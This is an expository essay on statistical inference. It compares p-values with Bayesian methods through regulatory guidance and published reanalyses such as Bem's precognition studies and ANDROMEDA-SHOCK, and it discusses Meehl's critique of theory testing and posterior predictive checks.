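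In 2015 the editors of *Basic and Applied Social Psychology*, David Trafimow and Michael Marks, banned p-values and confidence intervals and asked authors for fuller descriptive statistics. In a 2019 paper, Ronald Fricker and colleagues examined the 31 articles the journal published in 2016 and reported several cases in which authors claimed more than a significance test would have supported. Readers mostly could not tell when this had happened, because the articles lacked the information needed to check.

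The editors could reply that this standard assumes the method they had rejected. The complaint about missing information is harder to answer, because the ban removed both the p-value and the interval. Authors then had no routine way to express uncertainty, and some wrote as though their results were certain.

### What regulators now ask for

Drug regulators have to make yes-or-no decisions, so they cannot stop at describing a posterior. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on Bayesian analyses as the main evidence in drug trials. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes a typical success criterion as

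Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as beneficial, and c is the required posterior probability. The company running the trial has to justify both a and c in advance.

One option is to keep the Bayesian analysis but choose c by Neyman and Pearson's criterion, so that the trial has a conventional Type I error rate, usually 2.5% in one direction. In the running example, with a uniform prior and c = 0.975, 60 successes would be enough, because the posterior probability that the rate exceeds 0.5 is then 0.977. But a true rate of 0.5 produces 60 or more successes 2.8% of the time. Raising c to 0.98 moves the boundary to 61 successes and lowers the error rate to 1.8%.

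Alternatively, if the prior accurately summarises what people knew before the trial, the FDA would allow a direct reading of the posterior. A probability of 0.98 that the drug works then means a 2% chance that it doesn't, and the question is whether 2% is small enough for this disease and this drug. The draft also permits criteria that minimise expected loss, weighing the loss from approving an ineffective drug against the loss from rejecting an effective one.

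The FDA recognises that a false positive is defined differently for a Type I error rate than for a posterior probability, and it now asks companies to state which of the two they control. Researchers miss this distinction when they read a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

Much of the draft concerns priors that borrow from earlier data. The main trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection that the FDA approved in 2022, formally included results from an earlier trial. Under the draft, which is not binding, companies that borrow should explain why the old data are relevant, look for evidence that would justify scepticism, and express the prior's influence as an equivalent number of patients. Their final reports should give estimates with a measure of uncertainty, such as a credible interval, and show how the conclusions change under other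 priors. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, Ji (2026) stresses that the FDA is both allowing Bayesian methods and asking companies to justify their designs.

Many of these requirements overlap with Kruschke's guidelines, which are listed by the EQUATOR Network, a directory of reporting standards for health research. In Europe, the European Medicines Agency's *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) acknowledges that it is unclear when Bayesian methods are acceptable for confirming that a drug works. Its open questions include how much weight a prior may carry and which error rates could replace the Type I error rate when a trial borrows outside data. The agency plans to publish draft answers in September 2027 and a final version in June 2028.

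## What changes when published studies are reanalysed with Bayesian methods?

The 61 successes are invented, so no later experiment can show which analysis of them came closest to the truth. Published studies offer a better test because researchers have reanalysed some of them with Bayesian methods, and in two of the cases below other researchers then collected far more data on the same question.

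### Bem's experiments on precognition

In *Feeling the Future*, Bem (2011) tested whether people can respond to events that have not happened yet. In his first experiment, 100 Cornell students saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the picture and its position only after the guess. The students were right on 53.1% of the trials with erotic pictures (one-sided p = 0.01), but on only 49.8% of the other trials. Eight of the nine experiments gave significant results, and the effects averaged 0.22 standard deviations.

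In *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) recalculated the evidence as Bayes factors. For the alternative hypothesis, they needed a prior on the size of a precognitive effect. They did not feel qualified to guess one, so they used a default, the standard Cauchy distribution, which is centred on zero and has much heavier tails than a bell curve.

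Of the ten reanalysed tests, one favoured precognition by more than 3 to 1 and three favoured the null by more than 3 to 1. The other six gave only weak evidence either way. The first experiment had a p-value of 0.01 but favoured precognition by only 1.6 to 1.

Two of their other objections do not depend on this prior. Bem had also tried neutral, negative, positive and romantic pictures, and if one of those had given an effect instead, he might have told a different story to explain it. They also thought precognition very unlikely to begin with, partly because casinos make money. A gambler who foresaw 53.1% of roulette colours could start with 100 euros, bet 10 at a time, and have a 49% chance of reaching a million before going broke. To illustrate their scepticism, they gave precognition a prior probability of 10^−20. They calculated that about 2,000 participants who performed as well as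 Bem's would still be enough to overcome it.

Bem replied with two Bayesian statisticians, Utts and Johnson, in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?* They objected that the Cauchy prior is wildly unrealistic. It puts 57% of its probability on effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations and 6% on effects above 10, while effects in psychology are typically between 0.2 and 0.3. They substituted a bell curve centred on zero, with 90% of its probability on effects no larger than 0.5 in either direction.

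| Data | Bayes factor for precognition, Cauchy prior | Bayes factor for precognition, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| All nine experiments combined | 0.63 | 13,669 |

The new prior roughly triples the Bayes factor of a typical experiment. The combined Bayes factor is the product of all nine, so it rises more than 20,000-fold. Allowing only effects in the predicted direction raises it much further. Bem and colleagues calculated that a reader would then need to give the effect a prior probability of 10^−8 or lower to stay 95% sure of the null, which implies a combined Bayes factor of about five million.

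Their argument about the prior was the stronger one, since hardly anyone who believes in precognition expects effects of 0.8 standard deviations. But they took the nine experiments at face value when they calculated the figure of 13,669. *Failing the Future*, which reports three failed attempts to repeat Bem's finding on memory, mentions that his smaller experiments had the larger effects. One would expect this pattern if an experimenter stopped collecting data when the results looked good.

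### What the replications found

*Feeling the future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016) combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and reported a Bayes factor of about five billion in favour of precognition. This did not end the dispute, because sceptics could answer that combining experiments also combines their biases.

Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, tried to remove the biases. They repeated Bem's first experiment in ten laboratories, using a design that 15 proponents and 14 opponents of his interpretation had agreed on. Each guess went straight into a public archive, and outside auditors checked the procedure. The 2,115 participants guessed correctly in 49.89% of 37,836 erotic trials.

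They had decided in advance to draw a conclusion only if a frequentist regression and three Bayes factors all agreed. One Bayes factor used a uniform prior, and another used the prior that Bem, Utts and Johnson had proposed. The third used as its prior the posterior obtained by updating a uniform prior on Bem's own data, which had 828 correct and 732 wrong guesses. All four tests supported the null. Even with the prior from Bem's side, the counts favour the null by about 70 to 1.

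This shows that the rate is not near Bem's 53.1% under these conditions. It doesn't show that the rate is exactly 50%, because in their simulations the design supported the null more than half the time even when the true rate was 50.2%.

In *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025) ran three more replications online, with 26,483 participants. None found Bem's effect, but the hit rate in the standard version of the first study was 49.48%, which is below chance, so they planned a larger second study to test that departure from chance. Its hit rate was 49.65% in 127,000 trials (p = 0.013). The third study had a hit rate of 50.07% in 217,800 trials.

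A Bayes factor for the second study might have warned them, depending on the prior, but it would have been less useful than the third study. With a two-sided version of the prior from Bem's side, it favours the null by about 4 to 1, despite the p-value, but with a bell-curve prior whose standard deviation is half a percentage point, it favours a real departure by nearly 5 to 1.

So Wagenmakers and colleagues were right to doubt Bem's effect, but the replications do not show that their prior was right. With a more sensible prior on the effect size, his data as reported were strong evidence for precognition. The problem is most likely in how he obtained and selected the results, which changing that prior does not correct.

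### Do automatically generated tests help programmers?

Tools can generate software tests automatically, but people often find these tests hard to read. Ceccato and colleagues therefore studied whether they help or hinder debugging. Students debugged two Java programs in a limited time, using either generated or hand-written tests. The analysis used linear regression to predict the number of bugs fixed from the type of test, the program, the session, and the student's experience and ability.

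When Furia and colleagues refitted this regression, the coefficient for type of test was 0.651, meaning that students with generated tests fixed about two thirds of a bug more, all else equal. The standard error was 0.330, the p-value was 0.055, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.010 to 1.311. Ceccato and colleagues had treated the effect as borderline.

For the Bayesian version, Furia and colleagues kept the regression and gave the effect a very wide prior, a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 20 bugs. The posterior mean was 0.659, with a 95% credible interval from 0.011 to 1.332. Zero had been just inside the earlier interval and was now just outside, so by their rule the effect became significant.

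This difference matters little. They had calculated the confidence interval as the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, and the more exact multiplier for a normal distribution, 1.96, would have put its lower end at 0.004, just above zero. Their prior was nearly flat, and with a completely flat prior, the Bayesian interval for such a regression is the same as the ordinary t-interval, which includes zero whenever p is above 0.05. The small shift probably comes from the software's random sampling or its prior for the noise.

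Bayesian reanalysis mainly changes what the researcher can conclude. With a nearly flat prior, there is about a 97% probability that generated tests help, and the most plausible benefit is around two thirds of a bug.

Furia and colleagues then built a second model, in which they replaced the bell curve for the errors with a Poisson distribution, which suits counts because it never predicts a negative number of bugs. They also dropped the program and the session as predictors, since their effects had not been significant, and chose a prior that favoured a benefit from generated tests. The new coefficient was 0.493, with a 95% interval from 0.012 to 0.991. Exponentiating it shows that generated tests multiply the expected number of fixed bugs by about 1.6, with a 95% interval from 1.01 to 2.7.

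The result depends a little on the prior being centred away from zero. A prior of the same width centred on zero would have given a coefficient of about 0.44, and the interval would probably have included zero again. Using the same data to drop variables and then to estimate the remaining coefficients also makes the interval somewhat too narrow.

They used this model to ask whether generated tests can make up for a shortage of skilled programmers. One simulated team had 80% low-ability programmers and used generated tests 90% of the time. The other had 40% low-ability programmers and used the two kinds of test equally. The stronger team fixed 20% more bugs. By the same coefficients, it would have fixed about 40% more if both teams had used the two kinds of test equally, so the weaker team's heavier use of generated tests closed roughly half the gap. A manager can use an estimate like this,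 which p = 0.055 does not provide. But the estimate extrapolates from students to professional teams, and Furia and colleagues neither gave a margin of error nor checked it against new programmers.

### Which programming languages are faster?

Their other reanalysis uses Rosetta Code, a website where volunteers solve the same programming problems in many languages. Nanz and Furia had compared the running times of eight languages, two at a time. A rank-based significance test found a difference in 17 of the 28 pairs at the 0.05 level. With so many tests, some false positives are likely. The number of significant pairs fell to 15 under the mildest of three standard corrections for this problem, and to 7 under the two stricter ones.

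The Bayesian model estimates a typical speed advantage for each pair of languages, on a scale from −1 to 1. Zero means equal speed, 0.5 means that one language is twice as fast, and 0.9 means ten times as fast. The advantage observed on each task is the true advantage plus random noise. Furia and colleagues tried three priors: a uniform one, a bell curve centred on zero, and a bell curve based on the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, a separate collection of programs. They called a comparison conclusive if the posterior gave one language at least a 95% probability of being faster.

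| Prior | Conclusive pairs | Added to the original 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 19 | C# faster than F#, C# faster than Haskell |
| Centred on zero | 18 | C# faster than F# |
| From the Benchmarks Game | 22 | C# faster than F#, Go faster than Java, and F#, Haskell and Python all faster than Ruby |

All 17 original differences held under every prior. The most interesting change is C# against F#, which had an original p-value of 0.182 and whose new result was the same under every prior. The change came from replacing a test that ranked the differences in running time with a model that averages speed ratios, not from the prior. Judging from the reported posterior, an ordinary t-test on those ratios would have given a p-value of about 0.04 for C# against F# and about 0.09 for C# against Haskell. The Haskell result counts as conclusive only because the Bayesian criterion is one-sided.

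Some language comparisons remained uncertain. With either of the first two priors, the posterior for F# against Python is centred almost exactly on zero. With the Benchmarks prior, F# has a 73% probability of being faster than Python, and Haskell has an 82% probability. Furia and colleagues conclude that these comparisons need more data.

For F# against Ruby, the estimated advantage of F# rises from 0.03 with a uniform prior to 0.72 with the Benchmarks prior. Furia and colleagues take this as a sign that the Rosetta data are too weak on this pair. A simpler explanation may be that the software received variances where it expected standard deviations. They describe the prior as a bell curve centred on an advantage of 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.31, cut off at 1, so its median is about 0.69. Data centred near zero should have pulled the estimate below that. The reported figures would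 fit a standard deviation of about 0.1, which is 0.31 squared, and the same substitution also fits the two comparisons with Python. If the software did receive variances, the priors were much narrower than intended, and the 22 conclusive pairs overstate what the two collections jointly support.

Furia and colleagues also think that multiple testing is generally not an issue for Bayesians, because they estimate sizes instead of making 28 yes-or-no decisions. This argument is most convincing when one model covers all the comparisons and pulls extreme estimates towards the rest. But Furia and colleagues analysed each pair separately with a uniform prior, so nothing pulled in estimates that were extreme by chance. Counting the conclusive pairs also requires a yes-or-no decision about each one.

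### A near miss in septic shock

Doctors treating septic shock, a collapse of the circulation caused by infection, have to judge when a patient has had enough fluid. The ANDROMEDA-SHOCK trial, which Hernández and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2019, compared using the level of lactate in the blood as a guide with using capillary refill time, which is how quickly colour returns to a fingertip after someone presses it.

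Among 424 patients, 34.9% of those whose treatment was guided by refill time died within 28 days, against 43.4% of those whose treatment was guided by lactate. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates in the two groups, was 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.02 and p = 0.06. The published conclusion was that the refill strategy "did not reduce" mortality. The data do not justify that conclusion, because they were compatible with anything from a large benefit to a slight harm.

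Zampieri and colleagues reanalysed the trial in 2020 with four priors, from optimistic to pessimistic. Under all four, the probability that the refill strategy lowered mortality was above 90%. A rough calculation from the published hazard ratio gives a similar result. It uses a sceptical prior centred on no effect, with 95% of its probability on hazard ratios between 0.5 and 2. The posterior hazard ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 1.04, and the probability of some benefit is 95%.

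The successor, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, appeared in 2025 with nearly 1,500 patients. It compared a more elaborate treatment plan guided by refill time with usual care. Patients on the plan did better on the trial's main outcome, which ranked patients by death, then by how long they needed life support, then by time in hospital. Mortality was almost identical, 26.5% against 26.6%, and the benefit came mainly from shorter life support.

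Under the sceptical prior, the posterior implied about a 9% chance that a second trial of this size would show no reduction in deaths, so such a result counts against the forecast but doesn't refute it. If both trials measured the same effect, combining them gives a hazard ratio of about 0.92 and lowers the probability of some benefit from 95% to about 84%.

The two trials may not have measured the same effect, because the comparison group was different and far fewer patients died in the second trial. We might also expect such forecasts to be too hopeful, because people tend to reanalyse trials that had an impressive estimate but narrowly missed significance, and impressive estimates are more often exaggerated than understated. A sceptical prior allows for this exaggeration only if it is sceptical enough.

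### Which gains needed Bayes' theorem?

Much of the improvement in these cases did not require Bayesian methods. The frequentist results already included the estimates of two thirds of a bug and a hazard ratio of 0.75, and anyone who read their confidence intervals would not have taken p = 0.055 or p = 0.06 to mean "no effect". Poisson regression also has a standard frequentist form, which can be used to simulate teams of programmers. Furia and colleagues grant that such simulations are possible, though easy to get wrong, despite having written earlier that only a Bayesian can make such predictions.

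Comparing the null with an alternative doesn't require a prior either. Wagenmakers and colleagues themselves mention that Neyman and Pearson's procedure and simple likelihood ratios can also do it. Kekecs and colleagues also ran a frequentist test of the hypothesis that at least 51% of guesses would be correct, and rejected it with p below 0.001. This result supports the null for practical purposes about as well as their Bayes factors did.

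A frequentist could not have given the 97% probability that generated tests help, or the 95% probability that the refill strategy saves lives, because both require a prior. These are the probabilities a manager or a doctor would want to know. The 9% forecast for the second trial also required a prior. It measured how poorly the posterior predicted the mortality result, which nobody could have calculated from "p = 0.06".

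Bayes' theorem also gives a rule for using earlier results in a new analysis, as with Bem's 1,560 guesses or the Benchmarks data. Frequentists can pool data from several studies in a meta-analysis, so this advantage is clearest when the earlier information is something other than a data set, such as the general expectation that compiled languages run faster than interpreted ones. But as the Ruby comparison shows, a prior strong enough to help can also decide the answer, and a mistake in the prior is easy to miss unless someone compares it with the posterior.

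The close match between the two debugging analyses is not typical. Furia and colleagues warn that confidence and credible intervals coincide only in simple cases, such as estimating the mean of a bell curve with a particular uninformative prior. They can differ greatly in a complicated model with little data.

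## Does refuting the null, by either method, support the scientific theory?

Suppose further trials removed all doubt that the success rate in the running example is above 0.5. The researcher ran the experiment because her theory predicted a high rate, and she now reasons:

- If my theory is right, the rate is above 0.5.
- The rate is above 0.5.
- Therefore my theory is right.

Logicians call this *affirming the consequent*, and it is invalid even when both premises are certain. In Widaman's example, if it is raining, there are clouds, but it is often cloudy without raining. He thinks researchers use this form of argument more than any other.

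Refuting the null doesn't establish the scientific theory, because other theories may predict the same thing. Petrinovich (2021), in *What Behavioral Scientists Are Unwilling to Accept*, retells a case from the biologist John Alcock. When a male langur monkey takes over a harem, he kills the infants. He may gain by making their mothers fertile sooner, he may need the meat, or overcrowding may have made him abnormally violent. All three explanations predict the killings, so seeing more of them wouldn't help anyone choose. Alcock looked for predictions that differed among the explanations, and the evidence he found counted heavily against overcrowding and somewhat less against the need for meat.

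Researchers may believe they are using modus tollens instead. Gelman's *Confirmationist and falsificationist paradigms of science* reproduces an exchange in which Mayo reconstructs their reasoning. They argue that if the theory were false, we would not get significant results, and since we got them, they are evidence for the theory. The conditional premise is false whenever something else could produce the effect. Gelman doubts that these researchers are trying to falsify anything they care about. They put at risk only the null, which they never believed, and when others fail to replicate their finding, they explain why the theory survives.

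As in Pólya's pattern, a successful prediction can still make a theory more probable. If a theory T implies an effect E, Bayes' theorem reduces to

P(T | E) = P(T) / P(E)

so the gain depends only on how improbable the effect was beforehand. An effect with a prior probability of 0.1 makes the theory ten times as probable. One with a prior probability of 0.95 raises the theory's probability by about a twentieth of its value.

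### Weak and strong tests

The American psychologist Paul Meehl thought that most of the effects his colleagues predicted were far too probable beforehand. In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), he compared their practice with that of physicists. A physical theory usually predicts a number, and physicists test whether the measurements depart from it, so a significant result counts against the theory. A psychological theory usually predicts only that one group will score higher than another. Psychologists test the hypothesis of no difference, and a significant result counts in the theory's favour.

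More data therefore have opposite effects in the two fields. In the running example, suppose a weak theory predicts only that the rate is above 0.5, and a strong theory predicts that it is 0.6. The table shows which observed rates would let each theory pass a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Trials | The weak theory passes if the observed rate is | The strong theory passes if the observed rate is |
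|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.61 or higher | about 0.50 to 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 0.51 or higher | about 0.59 to 0.61 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.501 or higher | about 0.599 to 0.601 |

The 61 successes let both theories pass, and neither should get much credit. With a million trials, the strong theory would have survived a very demanding test, but almost any departure in the right direction would satisfy the weak one. Cohen, who attacked the weak use of significance tests, called the strong use "certainly a valid procedure". (Rejecting a rate of 0.6 would still not be a deduction, for the same reason as rejecting 0.5.)

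Meehl (2003) urged psychologists to invent theories that predict a point or a narrow range. Gelman (*OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and*, 2026) agrees with him about the problem but doubts this solution, because too much goes on in a person's head for physics-style models to fit. He would rather build the best model available, knowing it is imperfect, and collect data until he can improve it.

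A prediction can be moderately risky without specifying an exact value. Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, imagines a theorist who cannot say how large a correlation should be but would consider anything below 0.35 hardly consistent with the theory. A small positive correlation would then count against the theory.

### Is there always an effect?

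In 1966 the University of Minnesota gave a questionnaire to 57,000 high-school seniors. Meehl and David Lykken cross-tabulated 15 of the variables, including the father's occupation, birth order, religious preference and whether the student liked school. All 105 pairs were significantly related, and 101 of them had p-values below one in a million. If all the variables had been unrelated, about five pairs would have been significant. When Meehl and Lykken treated each hobby and club as a separate variable, they got 990 tables, and 92% of them were significant.

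Some of the relationships are easy to explain and some are baffling. For example, 83% of Baptist students said they enjoyed dancing, compared with 68% of Lutherans. Meehl insists that these relationships are real rather than Type I errors, and he calls this background of correlations the "crud factor".

He thinks an exact null is nearly always false in such research. Two groups of people who differ in religion or income also differ in many other ways. Their average scores on a test could be exactly the same only if every cause of the score were equal in both groups or the differences cancelled out perfectly. Even Cohen, who thought the null is always false, allowed that testing it may make sense in randomised experiments and in studies of clairvoyance.

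A sample of 57,000 people makes even trivial correlations significant, but Cohen says that many of the Minnesota relationships were much larger than significance required. Meehl adds that the scales of a widely used personality questionnaire typically correlate with one another at 0.35 to 0.40. However, scales from the same questionnaire share a format, which inflates their correlations, and Meehl admits that nobody knows the average size of the crud factor in any field.

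If the null is always false, rejecting it depends on having enough data, and a theory can gain support only by predicting the direction of the difference. Meehl imagines drawing theories from one urn and experiments from another, pairing them at random, and arbitrarily declaring which group should score higher. As power approaches 1, half of the experiments will give a significant result in the "predicted" direction, even though the theories have no connection to them. He compares this to a meteorological theory that correctly predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

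Even a perfectly reliable prediction of this kind can at most double the odds on a theory, however small the p-value. A theory with a prior probability of 0.1 would reach only 0.18. Even doubling is an overestimate, because researchers can often guess the direction by common sense. Meehl later calculated that at more ordinary sample sizes, with 37 people in each group and an average background correlation of 0.30, a worthless theory has about a one in three chance of success.

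*Nudging aside Meehl's paradox* attributes this weak support to directional predictions rather than to significance tests, and recommends that a theory make several such predictions at once. A worthless theory would predict five independent directions correctly only one time in 32. This is an improvement, but directions are seldom independent in observational data. For example, ability tests nearly all correlate positively with one another, so a theory that predicts one direction correctly will probably predict the others correctly too.

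Randomised experiments may differ because random assignment makes the treatment independent of people's existing characteristics. Any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance, which the test allows for, so if the treatment has no effect, the null is exactly true. In 1990 Meehl exempted pure experiments from his argument, though not those whose conclusion depends on how a treatment interacts with a trait such as introversion. In 1967, however, he had thought that almost any treatment would slightly affect attention or arousal, and he had confidently predicted that, in a large enough sample, hungry people would name colours at a different speed from people who had just eaten.

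This is plausible for treatments that people can notice, but much less so where no known cause connects the treatment to the outcome. An exact null can remain unrejected after more than 200,000 trials, as it did in the last precognition study by Walleczek and colleagues.

Even a well-run experiment can show an effect without showing what explains it. Meehl's students used to object that significance tests had worked well in agriculture, where Fisher developed them. He answered that someone who tests whether manure is better than potash for growing corn has hardly any theory beyond the claim that one group of plots will yield more. Freud's theory of dreams contains far more than any statistical hypothesis derived from it, so confirming the hypothesis supports much less of the theory.

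### What a failed prediction refutes

If successful predictions prove so little, a researcher might rely on failed ones, for which modus tollens is valid. But a theory seldom predicts an observation by itself. In one of Meehl's examples, a researcher studies whether introverts and extraverts differ in their need for company under stress. She frightens students by telling them falsely that they failed an exam, then asks them to make up stories about pictures and scores the stories for signs of wanting company. Her prediction depends on five things:

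- T, the theory about introverts, extraverts and stress.
- At, the auxiliary assumption that news of a failed exam makes students anxious.
- Ai, the assumption about the instrument, which is that the stories reveal a wish for company.
- Cn, the conditions, meaning that the experimenter carried out the procedure as described.
- Cp, the clause "other things being equal", which would fail if the best students became angry instead of anxious.

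In the notation that Widaman uses for Meehl's argument, where D is the predicted result, modus tollens becomes:

- If (T and At and Ai and Cn and Cp), then D.
- Not D.
- Therefore not (T and At and Ai and Cn and Cp).

The conclusion means that at least one of the five is false, but it doesn't identify which. Elsewhere in his 1990 paper, Meehl gives two auxiliary assumptions a probability of 0.85 each, the "other things equal" clause 0.80 and the conditions 0.90. If these are independent, the probability that all four hold is 0.52. Suppose the theory starts at 0.5, and the prediction is equally likely to fail whichever part is false. A definite failure then lowers the theory's probability to 0.32, whereas simple modus tollens would lower it to zero.

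Scientists can also protect a strong theory from a failed prediction by rejecting another assumption instead. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and they soon found Neptune. They also looked for another planet to explain why Mercury strayed from its path, but they found none, and this time Newton's theory turned out to be wrong.

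### Chow's defence

The psychologist Siu Chow thought that critics blamed significance tests for failing to do a job that belongs to the larger argument about the theory. *Significance Tests and Deduction* (Chow, 1989) says this argument begins with the premise that if the theory's implication and the auxiliary assumptions are true, the data will show a certain pattern. The experiment supplies the second premise, which is either that the data match this pattern or that they don't. A significance test gives the researcher an objective rule for choosing between the two. The researcher rejects the theory if the data don't match and considers it still tenable if they do.

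Chow concedes that affirming the consequent proves nothing. He holds that a theory becomes acceptable only by surviving many different experiments and doing better than its rivals. He also thinks a larger effect supports a theory no more than a smaller one does, because an argument is either valid or invalid.

Chow's critic Robert Folger had objected that a prediction might fail because an auxiliary assumption is false. Chow replies that a responsible experimenter believes her assumptions before the experiment and shouldn't claim to be unsure of them just because the prediction failed. He adds that if she has good reason to doubt them, she should discard the data and run a better experiment.

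This is sensible advice against making excuses, but it doesn't answer Folger. Believing the assumptions beforehand doesn't make them true, and an unexpected result is often the best reason to doubt them. Chow is right that a test can supply one premise of a larger argument, but that premise may well be false. With a power of 0.6, the test will give "no match" for a true theory 40% of the time, even if every auxiliary assumption holds. Meehl compares this to a chemist testing for acids with papers that give the wrong answer 40% of the time.

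The size of the effect also matters when the theory predicts only a direction. If the background correlations in a field are around 0.3, a significant correlation of 0.1 is no reason to believe a theory that predicted a positive one.

### Sixteen successes out of twenty

Researchers often judge a theory by counting its successes across published studies. Cohen reports Meehl's 1986 estimate for a theory with 16 significant results and 4 failures. If every null were true, each study would have at most a 5% chance of a significant result, and the chance of 16 or more in 20 would be below one in 10^17. Yet Meehl concluded that the theory was probably false. He allowed for the crud factor and for unpublished failures, assumed a power of 0.75, and estimated that the record was equally probable whether the theory was true or not. He gave theories in the softer areas of psychology a prior probability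 below 0.10, so the posterior probability was also below 0.10.

Figures from Meehl's 1990 paper show how a true and a false theory can have similar records. He assumes that a true theory succeeds only when its auxiliary assumptions hold and the test has enough power, while a false theory succeeds through the crud factor. He also assumes that all the successes get published, but only about a quarter of the failures.

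| | Theory true | Theory false |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in 100 studies | 59 | 43 |
| Failures that get published | 11 | 15 |
| Share of successes in print | 84% | 74% |
| Probability of exactly 16 successes in 20 published studies | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The record of 16 out of 20 favours the theory by only about 1.1 to 1, which raises its probability from a pessimistic prior of 0.10 to 0.11. The increase would be small even with a less pessimistic prior, since someone who started at 0.5 would end at about 0.51.

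These figures depend heavily on Meehl's assumptions. His figure of 59 successes leaves out one of the two auxiliary assumptions he lists. Including it gives 50 successes, which make up 79% of published results, and a posterior probability of 0.12. He also assumes that a true theory never succeeds when something else in the conjunction is false, although the crud factor should produce successes in some of those studies too. With that correction, about 90% of published results would be successes for a true theory, and 16 successes out of 20 would be twice as probable if the theory were false. So the record could count slightly for the theory or moderately against it, depending on quantities nobody has measured. This supports Meehl's broader claim, that such counts are almost uninterpretable, more than it supports his particular estimate.

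Much of the weakness in the evidence for the theory comes from failed studies going unpublished. If journals published every study, 16 successes out of 20 would favour the theory by about 40 to 1 on Meehl's figures, or about 7 to 1 with both auxiliary assumptions included.

### The alternative nobody listed

A Bayesian analysis can show that an effect probably exists without showing that the theory behind it is probably true. Gelman points out that researchers make the same mistake as with p-values if they treat a 95% posterior interval that excludes zero as confirmation of their theory. With a uniform prior, the 61 successes gave a probability of 0.99 that the rate is above 0.5. Any theory that implies a rate above 0.5, including a rival one, can therefore have a probability of at most 0.99, and its probability can be far lower.

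Bayesians could instead assign probabilities to the theories themselves, but the posterior probabilities of the theories they compare always add up to 1. If all of those theories are wrong, the least bad one may still end up with a probability near 1. Adding "something else" as another hypothesis doesn't help much, because nobody can calculate how probable the data are under a hypothesis that doesn't specify anything.

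In the running example, streaks are an unlisted alternative. If the sequence switched between successes and failures only 25 times, the posterior would still give a probability of 0.99 to a rate above 0.5, because it depends only on the number of successes.

In *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013), Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argue that Bayesians should therefore test their models as well as update them. In a *posterior predictive check*, the researcher simulates new data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. Here she would draw a rate from the posterior, simulate 100 trials at that rate, count the switches, and repeat this thousands of times. The simulated sequences would average about 47 switches, and fewer than one in a thousand would have 25 or fewer. She would conclude that the model misses something about the order of the trials.

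This looks like probabilistic modus tollens again, because she faults the model for giving a low probability to so few switches. Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge that modus tollens strictly applies only if the data include something the model rules out. But they assume from the start that the model, like nearly every model in social science, is false. They use the check to find out where it fails so that they can improve it, not to work out how probable it is.

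This answer avoids the fallacy because they already held the conclusion and didn't need to infer it from the small probability. But it leaves open which failures should worry a researcher. With enough data, a false model will fail some check, just as a false null will eventually be rejected. A check on the number of successes would have found nothing wrong here, because the model was fitted to that number. The researcher found the problem by counting switches, which she did because she suspected streaks.

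John Kruschke made a related criticism in a 2013 comment, *Posterior Predictive Checks Can and Should Be Bayesian*. He agrees that researchers need checks to move beyond the models they started with, but he argues that a p-value from such a check is ambiguous and inconclusive without an alternative model. He suggests that even someone who notices a pattern in a graph, such as streaks, may be tacitly comparing the model with another. He recommends that the researcher make that comparison explicit by adding a parameter for streaks and estimating it from the data.

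Kruschke's proposal is better for deciding whether to replace the model, because a poor fit matters little if every rival fits worse. For the same reason, the valet's white ball was no evidence against the urn, even though that urn made it improbable. But the expanded model also has alternatives that the researcher has not listed. Even with its new parameter for streaks, it might fit poorly if the success rate rose steadily through the day, and she would have to notice that misfit before she could write down a model for it.
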